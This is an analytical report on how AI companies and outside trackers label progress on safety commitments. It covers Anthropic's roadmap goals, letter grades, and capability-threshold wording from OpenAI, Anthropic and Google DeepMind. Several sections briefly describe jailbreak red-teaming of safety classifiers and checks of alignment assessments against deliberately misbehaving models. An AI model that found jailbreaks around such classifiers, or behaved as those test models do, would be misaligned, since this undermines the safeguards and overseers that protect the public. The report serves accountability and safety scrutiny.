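# Status labels and the text behind them in AI company safety reporting

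## What do status labels in AI safety reporting summarise?

A status label is a word, tick, score band or grade that places progress on a commitment in one of a few categories. AI companies put labels such as "completed" on their own safety goals, and outside organisations give the companies ticks, percentages and letter grades. The label, often a single word, summarises a longer text called the narrative disclosure, in which the company describes what it did, did not do or changed. This text can be more than a hundred pages long.

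Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which companies made publicly when no law required them. Much of what outsiders try to track comes from three sets of commitments from 2023 and 2024.

### Three sets of promises

President Biden convened seven companies at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy texts, has the announcement under the title *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces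 New AI Actions* (2024).

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with both staff and outsiders taking part;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
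4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Only two of these call for public reports. Number 6 has companies publish a report with every significant new model, including its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, and number 1 has them describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports. A company could fully keep number 3 without leaving any public evidence that it had. The Associated Press story that ran as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the commitments also gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

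The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments are narrower than the White House ones and have a deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. They included all seven companies from the first White House round, plus Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

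Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and describe what it would do if it reached one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they do this, except where transparency would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and no outside body decides when that exception applies.

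The G7 governments issued the third set, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, in October 2023. Most of its eleven actions overlap with the White House list; the additions include published risk management policies, work on technical standards, and protections for personal data and intellectual property. Like the White House, the G7 wanted a transparency report with every significant release. But the code has no list of signatories, and any company, university or public body may endorse it.

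The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Its list of submissions now includes Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in Korea. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under a common brand. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, and the OECD warns that a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

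### The documents companies publish

Safety frameworks are the central documents because they contain a company's promises about severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. Most of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. METR also quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

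A framework sets out a company's plans. When the company releases a model, it publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) with the model's test results and the company's judgement of the risks. Risk reports are broader in scope. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each covers all the models it has released to the public, along with some it uses only internally, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, is about a hundred pages long.

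Goal roadmaps describe planned work. Anthropic calls the entries in its roadmap "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and distinguishes them from hard commitments. A status line in the roadmap can be as short as "Completed October 6, 2026", which appears above the text of the original goal in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

Finally, transparency pages are standing web pages where a company collects its policies, reports and updates. Companies can be surprisingly frank on them. For example, Anthropic's update page (2026) has an October 2024 entry that lists four ways the company had fallen short of the letter of its framework, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late.

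### From a text to a label

To label a document, a coder (a person or a program) reads the text and applies a rule to choose one of a few permitted answers. Four types of answer are common.

Yes/no labels are the simplest. METR used them to compare the twelve frameworks, marking each of nine elements as present or absent. It found, for instance, that all twelve include some provision for accountability, but only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Three-level labels add a middle category, usually "partial".

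Percentages allow finer distinctions. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling (2025) scored the frameworks as percentages and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already used by any of its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median.

Letter grades are the most familiar type of label and the hardest to break down into their parts. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and converted the result to a letter on the scale American colleges use. Converting the averages to letters loses some information. OpenAI averaged 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and both received a C, although OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+.

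An invented example shows how much a status label depends on the rule used to assign it. Suppose a company promises: "Before we release a major model, we will test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, have an outside group repeat the tests, and publish the results." The promise has three components, or parts that a coder can check separately. A year later the company writes that it ran its own tests, that an outside group tested an earlier version of the model, and that it has not yet published any results. A fair coder might call one component met, one half met and one unmet. Here is the status that account would get under each of seven rules.

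| Rule | Working | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, every component required | 1 of 3 fully met | Not met |
| Yes/no, any real progress counts | Some testing took place | Met |
| Three levels | Some components met, others not | Partial |
| Percentage, half credit allowed | (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 | 50% |
| Percentage, full credit only | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% |
| Letter, as a share of a 4.0 scale | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | C |
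| Letter, with a pass mark of 60% | 50% is below the pass mark | F |

None of these rules is dishonest, and the facts about the company are the same in every row. A reader doesn't learn much from a label unless the rule is printed beside it.

### Four things a label may describe

Labels also differ in what they describe, and this probably causes worse confusion, because the same word can stand for very different claims.

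Some labels record only that a document exists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, showed frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories and none from six. IBM and Samsung were hard to classify even on this basis. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. METR says that listing a document does not mean it endorses the content.

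Stelling's percentages describe the content of the frameworks. A company can earn a tick for having a framework and still score poorly on its content, as most did. If 51% is almost triple the median, the median is below 20%.

Reading the framework more closely will not settle whether the company then did what it wrote. The Future of Life Institute tries to assess conduct in its risk assessment domain, where it tells reviewers to look at assessments that companies have carried out and to disregard stated intentions. Conduct is difficult to assess from the outside, and Stelling found it hard to determine from the frameworks whether companies had kept their commitments at all.

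A company may do everything it said it would while the risk stays high. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of "substantive outcomes". The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge in its risk reports when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Anthropic could therefore be labelled fully compliant while reporting significant risk, without contradiction. Conversely, a company with no framework may have models too weak to do much harm.

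Someone who sees a tick beside "published a safety framework" and concludes that the company's models are safe has assumed that the framework is good, that the company follows it, and that following it makes the models safe. Overall grades make these assumptions easier to miss. The Future of Life Institute's single letter grade combines indicators on participation in the Seoul commitments and Hiroshima reporting, the content of safety frameworks, the testing companies carried out, and how models perform on safety benchmarks, so many different combinations of results could produce a C+.

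### Who reads the labels, and what a wrong one costs

Journalists, policy staff and possibly companies read status labels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's letter grades for the leading and failing companies, but not the 37 indicators behind them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a civil society page called the Seoul Commitment Tracker in its account of the Seoul promises. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he is not a neutral source.

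A label can overstate or understate progress relative to what the text or evidence supports. In the invented example, "met" is plainly an overstatement. "Not met" is accurate for readers who know that the rule requires every component, but it understates progress for those who take it to mean that the company did nothing.

Overstated status labels matter most when officials are deciding whether companies' promises are enough. The White House signatories intended their commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and overstated labels make that regulation look less urgent than it may be.

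Understating a company's compliance can discourage candour. Under a strict yes/no rule, Anthropic's three-day delay counts as a broken promise, but a company that was equally late and didn't disclose it would still be marked as compliant. If coders treat an admitted shortfall as harshly as a complete failure, companies have less reason to disclose one.

It can be hard to tell whether a low grade understates a company's safety practices, because a letter does not distinguish weak practice from missing evidence. Mistral received an F from the Future of Life Institute and complained to Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly, since their customers can build in the safety controls they need. The grade may also reflect a lack of information. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, which the institute had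 designed to fill gaps in the public record, and all three failing grades went to companies in that group. Their safety practices may be as poor as the grades suggest, but the reviewers had less to read about them.

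## When a company labels its own progress, does its text agree?

A company that grades itself has a stake in the grade, but it also knows what it did, which outside graders often don't. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, is a useful example. Anthropic keeps an archive of goals it has finished or changed. For each one, it publishes a status line, the wording of the goal on a given date, and an update on what the company did, so anyone can check the label against the goal and the update on a single page.

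In late November 2026 the archive held five goals. Anthropic marked three "Completed" and one "Retired", and gave the fifth a sentence instead of a label. The labels are mostly accurate on a generous reading of the goals, but on a strict reading Anthropic fully met only one of the five, probably the least demanding.

### What Anthropic promised about grading

Anthropic introduced the roadmap in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also dropped an earlier commitment to pause development. Under the policy, Anthropic must maintain a roadmap, report whether it achieves the roadmap's goals, and set new ones when it does. The goals are not hard commitments, so Anthropic can miss one without breaching the policy.

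The policy has little detail on how the grading works. It doesn't list the permitted statuses, include a rule for half-finished goals, or require anyone outside the company to check a status. The closest thing to an outside check is indirect. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits to covering in its risk reports any changes to the roadmap "and any cases where we failed to meet our goals", and outside reviewers may then comment on those reports. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

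Anthropic set itself one rule about changing goals, which is to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it. It may still change a goal because it has learned something. The reason for a change therefore matters, but a one-word status cannot include it.

Commentators disagreed about whether soft goals were worth having. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than making commitments a company won't follow in practice. If GovAI is right, accurate grading matters even more, because a poor public grade is almost the only consequence Anthropic faces for missing a goal.

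Anthropic (2026) says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it removes some material from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Trust get the full text.

### Data retention

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" so that they can trust it with sensitive information, but keeping no data makes misuse harder to detect. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to write a comprehensive internal report by April 1 on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. Within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it had decided against one.

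It finished the report on March 29. On May 5 it announced that it would not set a new goal, because it was already working on a major project on data retention for certain future models and thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure.

The status line, "Completed May 5, 2026", is accurate but slightly understates Anthropic's timeliness. The goal had two deadlines, and the line gives only one date. A reader who compares that date with the April 1 target would conclude that Anthropic was five weeks late, but the report was three days early and the announcement came within its six-week limit.

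The goal's title, "Principles for data retention", could mislead in the other direction, because a reader who sees "Completed" beside it may assume that Anthropic now has such principles. The completed work was a document that outsiders cannot read and a decision about whether to set another goal. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic had also said it would set new roadmap goals based on the analysis, but the detailed terms did not require any, and it set none.

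### Internal red-teaming

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, to stop its models from helping people with weapons. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways around these safeguards. The red-teaming goal was to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic specified classifiers "focused on chemical and biological weapons" and said it would judge success through a report comparing the two sets of findings. It set a target date of January 1, 2027, and had only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

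The status is "Completed October 6, 2026", almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties the company had run between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

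This is a strong result, and Anthropic reports it in more detail than anything else in the archive. But it is narrower than the goal, because all the classifiers in the comparison were for biological weapons and Anthropic does not mention chemical weapons in the update. "Completed for biological weapons" would have been a better label. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the omission, such as a lack of recent chemical bounties to compare against, but it doesn't give one.

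A less obvious gap concerns the word "collective". Taking each participant's best submission is a sensible way to measure the quality of the crowd's best work, but it does not capture the variety of jailbreaks a crowd may find for the same question. Anthropic says it judged its own findings "more substantial in aggregate", which was the test it had set. It has not yet explained how it scored the submissions, but it plans to publish a longer post.

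The 24 pairs are also not fully independent, because they come from asking the same eight questions three times. Even so, an automated system that never lost to the best human entry probably meets the goal for biological weapons.

### "Moonshot" security research

Anthropic uses "moonshot" for unconventional security projects meant to protect it from the world's best-resourced attackers. The version of its moonshot goal that it eventually graded covered two projects, both due by September 30, 2026.

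In the extreme-security project, Anthropic would simulate very strict precautions at very small scale, including isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. It would explore what its main workflows would look like under these precautions and how much productivity it would lose. The other project was a prototype of "provable inference", a technique for signing a model's outputs so that the company can tell which weights produced them. If someone secretly modified a model after training, the signatures should reveal it.

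Anthropic labels its extreme-security project "Completed September 30, 2026". It is more guarded in the update, saying it believes it "broadly achieved the substantive components". It built prototype environments, ran workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It has begun putting those controls into production. It did not focus on physical security controls because it prioritized other work.

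Anthropic is more confident about the signing project, though it uses the odd phrase "broadly achieved the second goal in full". The prototype runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that models process) and caught one rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post titled "Progress on provable inference for large language models", so outsiders have technical material to examine.

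There is a good case for the label "Completed" even on the extreme-security project. Anthropic had promised to finish only Phase 1 by September 30, and it defined that phase as "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines". It had warned that it might give the project lower priority afterwards. Physical controls were part of the wider project, which had no deadline. On this reading, Anthropic finished the work that was due and then built prototype environments that were not yet due.

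That defence is weakest on the analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic reports the inventory but never clearly says that it did this analysis. On costs, it mentions tests of lost productivity, but nothing about money or staff. On timelines, it says only that it explored the systems with the longest lead times. This work might be the preliminary analysis, or Anthropic might never have combined it into one. Security could justify keeping the figures private, but Anthropic could confirm that the analysis exists without revealing anything sensitive.

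"Completed" is therefore right for the signing project and defensible for Phase 1. But it overstates progress to readers who expect the isolated networks and physical controls in the project Anthropic described. Using two separate labels or keeping the word "broadly" would have avoided most of the problem.

### Claude's Constitution

Claude's Constitution is the public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The goal of upholding it, with a target of October 1, 2026, was the most complicated in the archive. Anthropic promised to:

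- keep the public text in step with the version it trains models on;
- run an oversight process over a representative sample of training data, looking for egregious conflicts with the Constitution;
- describe that process in its risk reports;
- assess its models' alignment using interpretability, which means studying what happens inside a model, as well as tests of behaviour;
- thoroughly red-team its own arguments that the models are safe, probably by checking whether its assessments would catch models it had deliberately trained to misbehave;
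- audit certain riskier internal models as well as public ones.

On October 19 Anthropic gave the goal the status "Retired", but its update describes something closer to a mixed result. The company had kept the Constitution public and up to date, and had included interpretability evidence in all recent system cards. It had red-teamed its alignment arguments and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had also run the oversight process, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later re-run on a sample of training data again flagged nothing.

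An outside coder with a three-level scale would almost certainly have called this "partial". "Retired" describes what Anthropic did with the goal but doesn't indicate how much progress it made. The word understates progress if readers take it to mean that the company gave up on the work, because it did a good deal of it. It also lets Anthropic avoid writing "missed" beside a goal whose target date had passed 18 days earlier. Anthropic describes the archive as covering goals that it has "completed or meaningfully modified" and doesn't mention missed ones. It is unclear whether a retired goal counts as one that Anthropic "failed to meet", which would need discussion in a risk report.

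Anthropic's reasons are better than its label, since the policy allows changes like dropping a routine check because it found nothing new. One can object that a clean result on past training data is weak evidence about future data. Anthropic gives no reason for the reduced red-teaming.

Anthropic's forecasts also look a little backward in hindsight. In February, it had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not rely on interpretability and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. The interpretability work went well, and the shortfall Anthropic admitted was in red-teaming, which seems to belong with the parts it was more confident about.

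### A roadmap for policymakers

The last archived goal, due by July 1, 2026, was to "develop and share a set of ambitious policy proposals" for managing AI risks worldwide. Anthropic had in mind requirements that become stricter as risks increase, from basic transparency today to something like nuclear or financial regulation for the most dangerous systems. It also said it would develop and advocate for these proposals with a wide range of stakeholders.

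Instead of a one-word status, Anthropic wrote that as of July 8 "we consider our Advanced AI Framework to fulfill this goal". This is in some ways the most honest label of the five. It names the document that is supposed to satisfy the goal, so readers can judge for themselves, and "we consider" makes clear that the judgement is Anthropic's own. In the update below the label, Anthropic drops that qualifier and says it had completed the goal.

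The update is also the shortest of the five. In it, Anthropic does not explain why the framework is enough or say whom it worked with. July 8 is a week after the target, but that is when Anthropic recorded the goal as met. The framework may have come out earlier, so the status line doesn't show whether the company was late.

### The five goals, component by component

Here are the five goals divided into 19 components. On the strict reading, everything in the original wording counts as a promise, and Anthropic gets credit only for what its updates clearly report. On the lenient reading, Anthropic gets the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording, and descriptions of the wider project count as background. "Not shown" means Anthropic's update on the goal gives no clear evidence either way, although evidence may exist elsewhere. "Not due" means a lenient reader would not count the component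 as a promise for that date.

| Goal and status | Component | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention: "Completed" | Internal report by April 1 | Met | Met |
| | New goal, or a decision against one, within six weeks | Met | Met |
| Red-teaming: "Completed" | Match the bounty participants on biological weapons | Met | Met |
| | Match them on chemical weapons | Not shown | Not due |
| | Report comparing the findings | Partial | Met |
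| Moonshot: "Completed" | Inventory of what extreme security needs | Met | Met |
| | Preliminary analysis of costs and timelines | Partial | Met |
| | Decision on next steps within two weeks | Not shown | Met |
| | Simulation with isolated networks and physical controls | Partial | Not due |
| | Prototype for signing outputs | Met | Met |
| Constitution: "Retired" | Public text kept current | Met | Met |
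| | Oversight of training data | Partial | Met |
| | Description of that oversight in risk reports | Not shown | Not shown |
| | Assessments that use interpretability | Met | Met |
| | Thorough red-teaming of alignment arguments | Partial | Partial |
| | Audits of riskier internal models | Not shown | Not shown |
| Policymakers: "we consider" it fulfilled | Set of policy proposals | Met | Met |
| | Publication by July 1 | Not shown | Met |
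| | Advocacy with a range of stakeholders | Not shown | Not due |

Anthropic met 8 of the 19 components on the strict reading and 13 on the lenient one. These totals should not be used as a score, because the components require very different amounts of work. For example, writing an internal report is much easier than building a system that beats hundreds of bounty hunters.

If a goal needs every component, only data retention passes on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, every goal except the Constitution passes, and those are the four that Anthropic called completed or fulfilled. The company seems to have applied a lenient rule fairly consistently, without publishing it. A reader who knew the rule could interpret the labels correctly.

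On the strict reading, 11 components fall short, six of them because Anthropic's update doesn't include enough information to tell whether they were met. Anthropic could probably move several of these six to "met" by adding one line about each component, which would take little effort.

Anthropic had earlier reviewed itself more searchingly without using labels. In October 2024 it listed four shortfalls and explained each one separately. It admitted, for instance, that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged its own conduct favourably, saying all four posed minimal risk, but the shortfalls were easy to find. In the 2026 update on the Constitution, by contrast, the admission about red-teaming comes in the middle of a paragraph, after several achievements.

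### Dates and wording that changed on the way

Anthropic rewrote the moonshot goal twice before it reached its final form. In February, it had promised to choose and begin one to three security projects by April 1, with goals and timelines for each. It listed seven candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. On April 2, it announced that it had completed the goal by choosing two projects. One of them, signing outputs, was not among the seven, though Anthropic had allowed for projects outside the list.

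The new version set May 15 as the deadline for Phase 1 of the extreme-security project. On May 5, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30. It wanted to concentrate on a different goal, "Leveling up across the board", a long list of security improvements that it argued would do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

Those are respectable reasons, and Anthropic published them the same day. But the label "Completed September 30, 2026" makes the project look exactly on time, and it was on time only because Anthropic had extended the deadline by four and a half months.

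A smaller error followed in the May version of the roadmap, where Anthropic (2026) gave September 15 as one of the moonshot target dates, while the change log on the same page gave September 30. Anthropic corrected the target on July 29 and called September 15 a typo. The May log supports that explanation, since it had the right date months before the correction. The archive now shows only the corrected date.

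Anthropic also reworded its Constitution goal. It had originally said it would update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". On July 10 it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but the new wording can allow much more time. Suppose Anthropic revises the Constitution internally on January 1 and deploys a model trained on it on April 1. The public version would be due on April 1 under a literal reading of the old wording, and on June 30 under the new wording. Anthropic may always have meant the later date, since "relevant" was vague. The goal's status, "Retired", does not indicate that the wording changed.

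Anthropic deserves credit for making it possible for anyone to reconstruct all this. The archive contains eight dated versions of the five goals, printed under the status lines, and the roadmap has a log of every change. A company that wanted to hide a moved deadline could have overwritten the old page.

### The roadmap since October 19

As of November 24, 2026, Anthropic had logged no changes since October 19. Five goals remained open, with target dates but no interim status, so readers cannot tell which are on track.

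The wording of some goals will make their eventual labels hard to interpret. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic will either publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so, as with data retention, it can complete the goal either way. For "Leveling up across the board", due in July 2027, it aims to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list, so it could truthfully write "Completed" with a minority of them undone. On October 19 it added datacentre physical security to that goal, so physical protection is at least still in its plans. A proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, due on December 15, 2026, will be a simpler test of whether label and text agree.

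Part of the roadmap is out of date. Its closing section lists what Anthropic expects to have achieved by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which Anthropic thinks plausible as soon as early 2027. The list still includes the moonshot projects, internal red-teaming and the roadmap for policymakers, all of which Anthropic counts as done. It also includes "other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution", which comes from a goal Anthropic has retired. Anthropic had published the same list in May. Someone who read only that section would underestimate Anthropic's progress on red-teaming and would not know that it had retired the Constitution goal.

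Although Anthropic has retired the detailed goal, its policy still lists systematic alignment assessments, with red-teaming to test its methods, among the company's plans for the same stage of AI progress. According to a footnote, this list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, including in the roadmap. It is therefore hard to say whether the policy still commits Anthropic to all of that work.

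Anthropic and GovAI both hope that other AI developers will publish similar goals. Five goals at one company are little evidence of how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft would grade themselves. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, Anthropic also measures itself against five broad aims, including "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Unlike the roadmap's goals, that aim is too large to finish by a set date.

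## Do capability threshold labels match the evidence printed beside them?

A premature "Completed" on a roadmap misleads readers. A wrong threshold label can do more harm, because a company's safety framework ties safeguards to the label. If a company wrongly reports that a model has not reached a capability threshold, it may release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards than it promised.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a model's protections can depend on its label. Claude Sonnet 4 had the basic ASL-2 protections, which include training against harmful behaviour and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic screened the model's conversations in real time, ran bug bounties, vetted users who wanted exemptions from the screening, and had controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

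Other companies attach similar duties to their thresholds. When a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level, the company must prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body must approve the case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' policy changes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, model checkpoint encryption and other restrictions when GPT-6 Astra reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

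Safeguards like these cost money and can get in the way of legitimate customers, so companies have some reason to prefer "not reached".

### How the three companies word their labels

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, roughly, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models High, one level below Critical. In August 2026, before Astra's release, it wrote that on preliminary results it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". By September 3 it had decided, and it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

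Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and a model reaches it if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it could substitute for rare experts. A separate threshold covers AI systems that speed up AI research.

Anthropic often adds a sentence on how sure it is. In September, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

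Google DeepMind's framework includes the middle state. Version 2.0 had alert thresholds that flagged a model before it reached a critical capability level. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 also has "tracked" levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

These phrases make different claims about what a model can do and which safeguards it has:

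| Wording | Example | Claim about ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meets" the threshold | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | The model has the ability | Strengthened to match |
| "Cannot rule out" | Astra in August | Undecided | Not settled by the phrase |
| "Treat as having" | Claude Opus 5, CB-1 | None | Those for a model that has it |
| "Falls short", with some uncertainty | Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-2 | The model probably lacks it | Same biological safeguards for the public version as its predecessor |
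| Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cybersecurity | Close enough to flag | Existing safeguards stay active |

A coder who could choose only "reached" or "not reached" would probably mark the second, fourth and fifth rows "not reached". The Astra entry would have been out of date within weeks.

### When a label is a precaution

"Treat as having" is mostly a decision about safeguards. Anthropic used the phrase for Claude Opus 5 and CB-1. The phrase commits the company to protecting the model as if it could help people make known weapons, but not to the view that it can. A tracker could therefore correctly record "CB-1 reached" in a column about safeguards, but the same entry in a column about capability would overstate what Anthropic had found.

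Anthropic has used precaution this way since at least 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 while unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, according to the news site gentic.news. This seems like the right way to handle doubt, because waiting for proof would have left the model with weaker protection while nobody knew how dangerous it was.

A short label can hide a company's later move from assuming a capability as a precaution to concluding that the model has it. A tracker would probably show "CB-1" for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, while for Mythos 5.1 it wrote that it judged the model to have them.

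Readers could make the opposite mistake with CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to gentic.news, Anthropic put protections in place for both thresholds anyway. "CB-2 not crossed" therefore summarizes Anthropic's judgment fairly, but understates the company's worry and the safeguards in force.

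In February, Anthropic had written that it thought Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors. Within months, its assessment of such uplift changed from "not yet" to "significant", while the label for novel weapons stayed the same. The label may have been right each time, since helping experts is different from replacing them, but someone who followed only the labels would have missed the most important change in the text.

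Gentic.news argues that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards "not crossed", because a company that cannot measure an ability well has trouble showing that a model has it. A warning level set below the threshold would make doubt count in favour of caution instead. This is a good argument for Google DeepMind's approach, as long as reaching the warning level obliges the company to do something.

Mowshowitz is more cynical about the labels, though not about the companies' decisions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by Mowshowitz, takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. Mowshowitz expects a company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is obviously risky but technically below it. On this view, the safeguards are a better guide to what a company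 believes than the label.

### GPT-6 Astra: "Critical" for cybersecurity

OpenAI's label is the clearest of the three, and the test results broadly support it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. Because Astra maxed out the test, that score can't show how capable it is. Astra scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym.

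None of these scores can determine whether Astra is Critical, because the conditions use words such as "many" and "hardened" but set no passing score. Someone at OpenAI therefore had to decide that the evidence was enough. A model that fails most of the newer tasks could still succeed against many real systems, which is what the condition describes.

OpenAI's launch summary is also a little looser than its framework. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", while in the summary Astra works without a person guiding each step, which would allow some human help. The summary also leaves out the requirement that the model find flaws of every severity. OpenAI was probably writing for a general audience, but a strict coder should check the system card before treating the two descriptions as equivalent.

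If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of safety, because the label led it to add protections. But its motives were not purely cautious, since calling a model "Critical" is also a way to tell customers that it is very powerful.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: below CB-2

Anthropic decided that its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had still not reached CB-2. The evidence comes largely from exercises in which expert teams worked with the model and graders rated the teams' reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card.

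Some of the evidence suggests that the model may have reached the threshold. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model.

The results on quality support the opposite conclusion. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was. It concluded that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at telling which technical details mattered.

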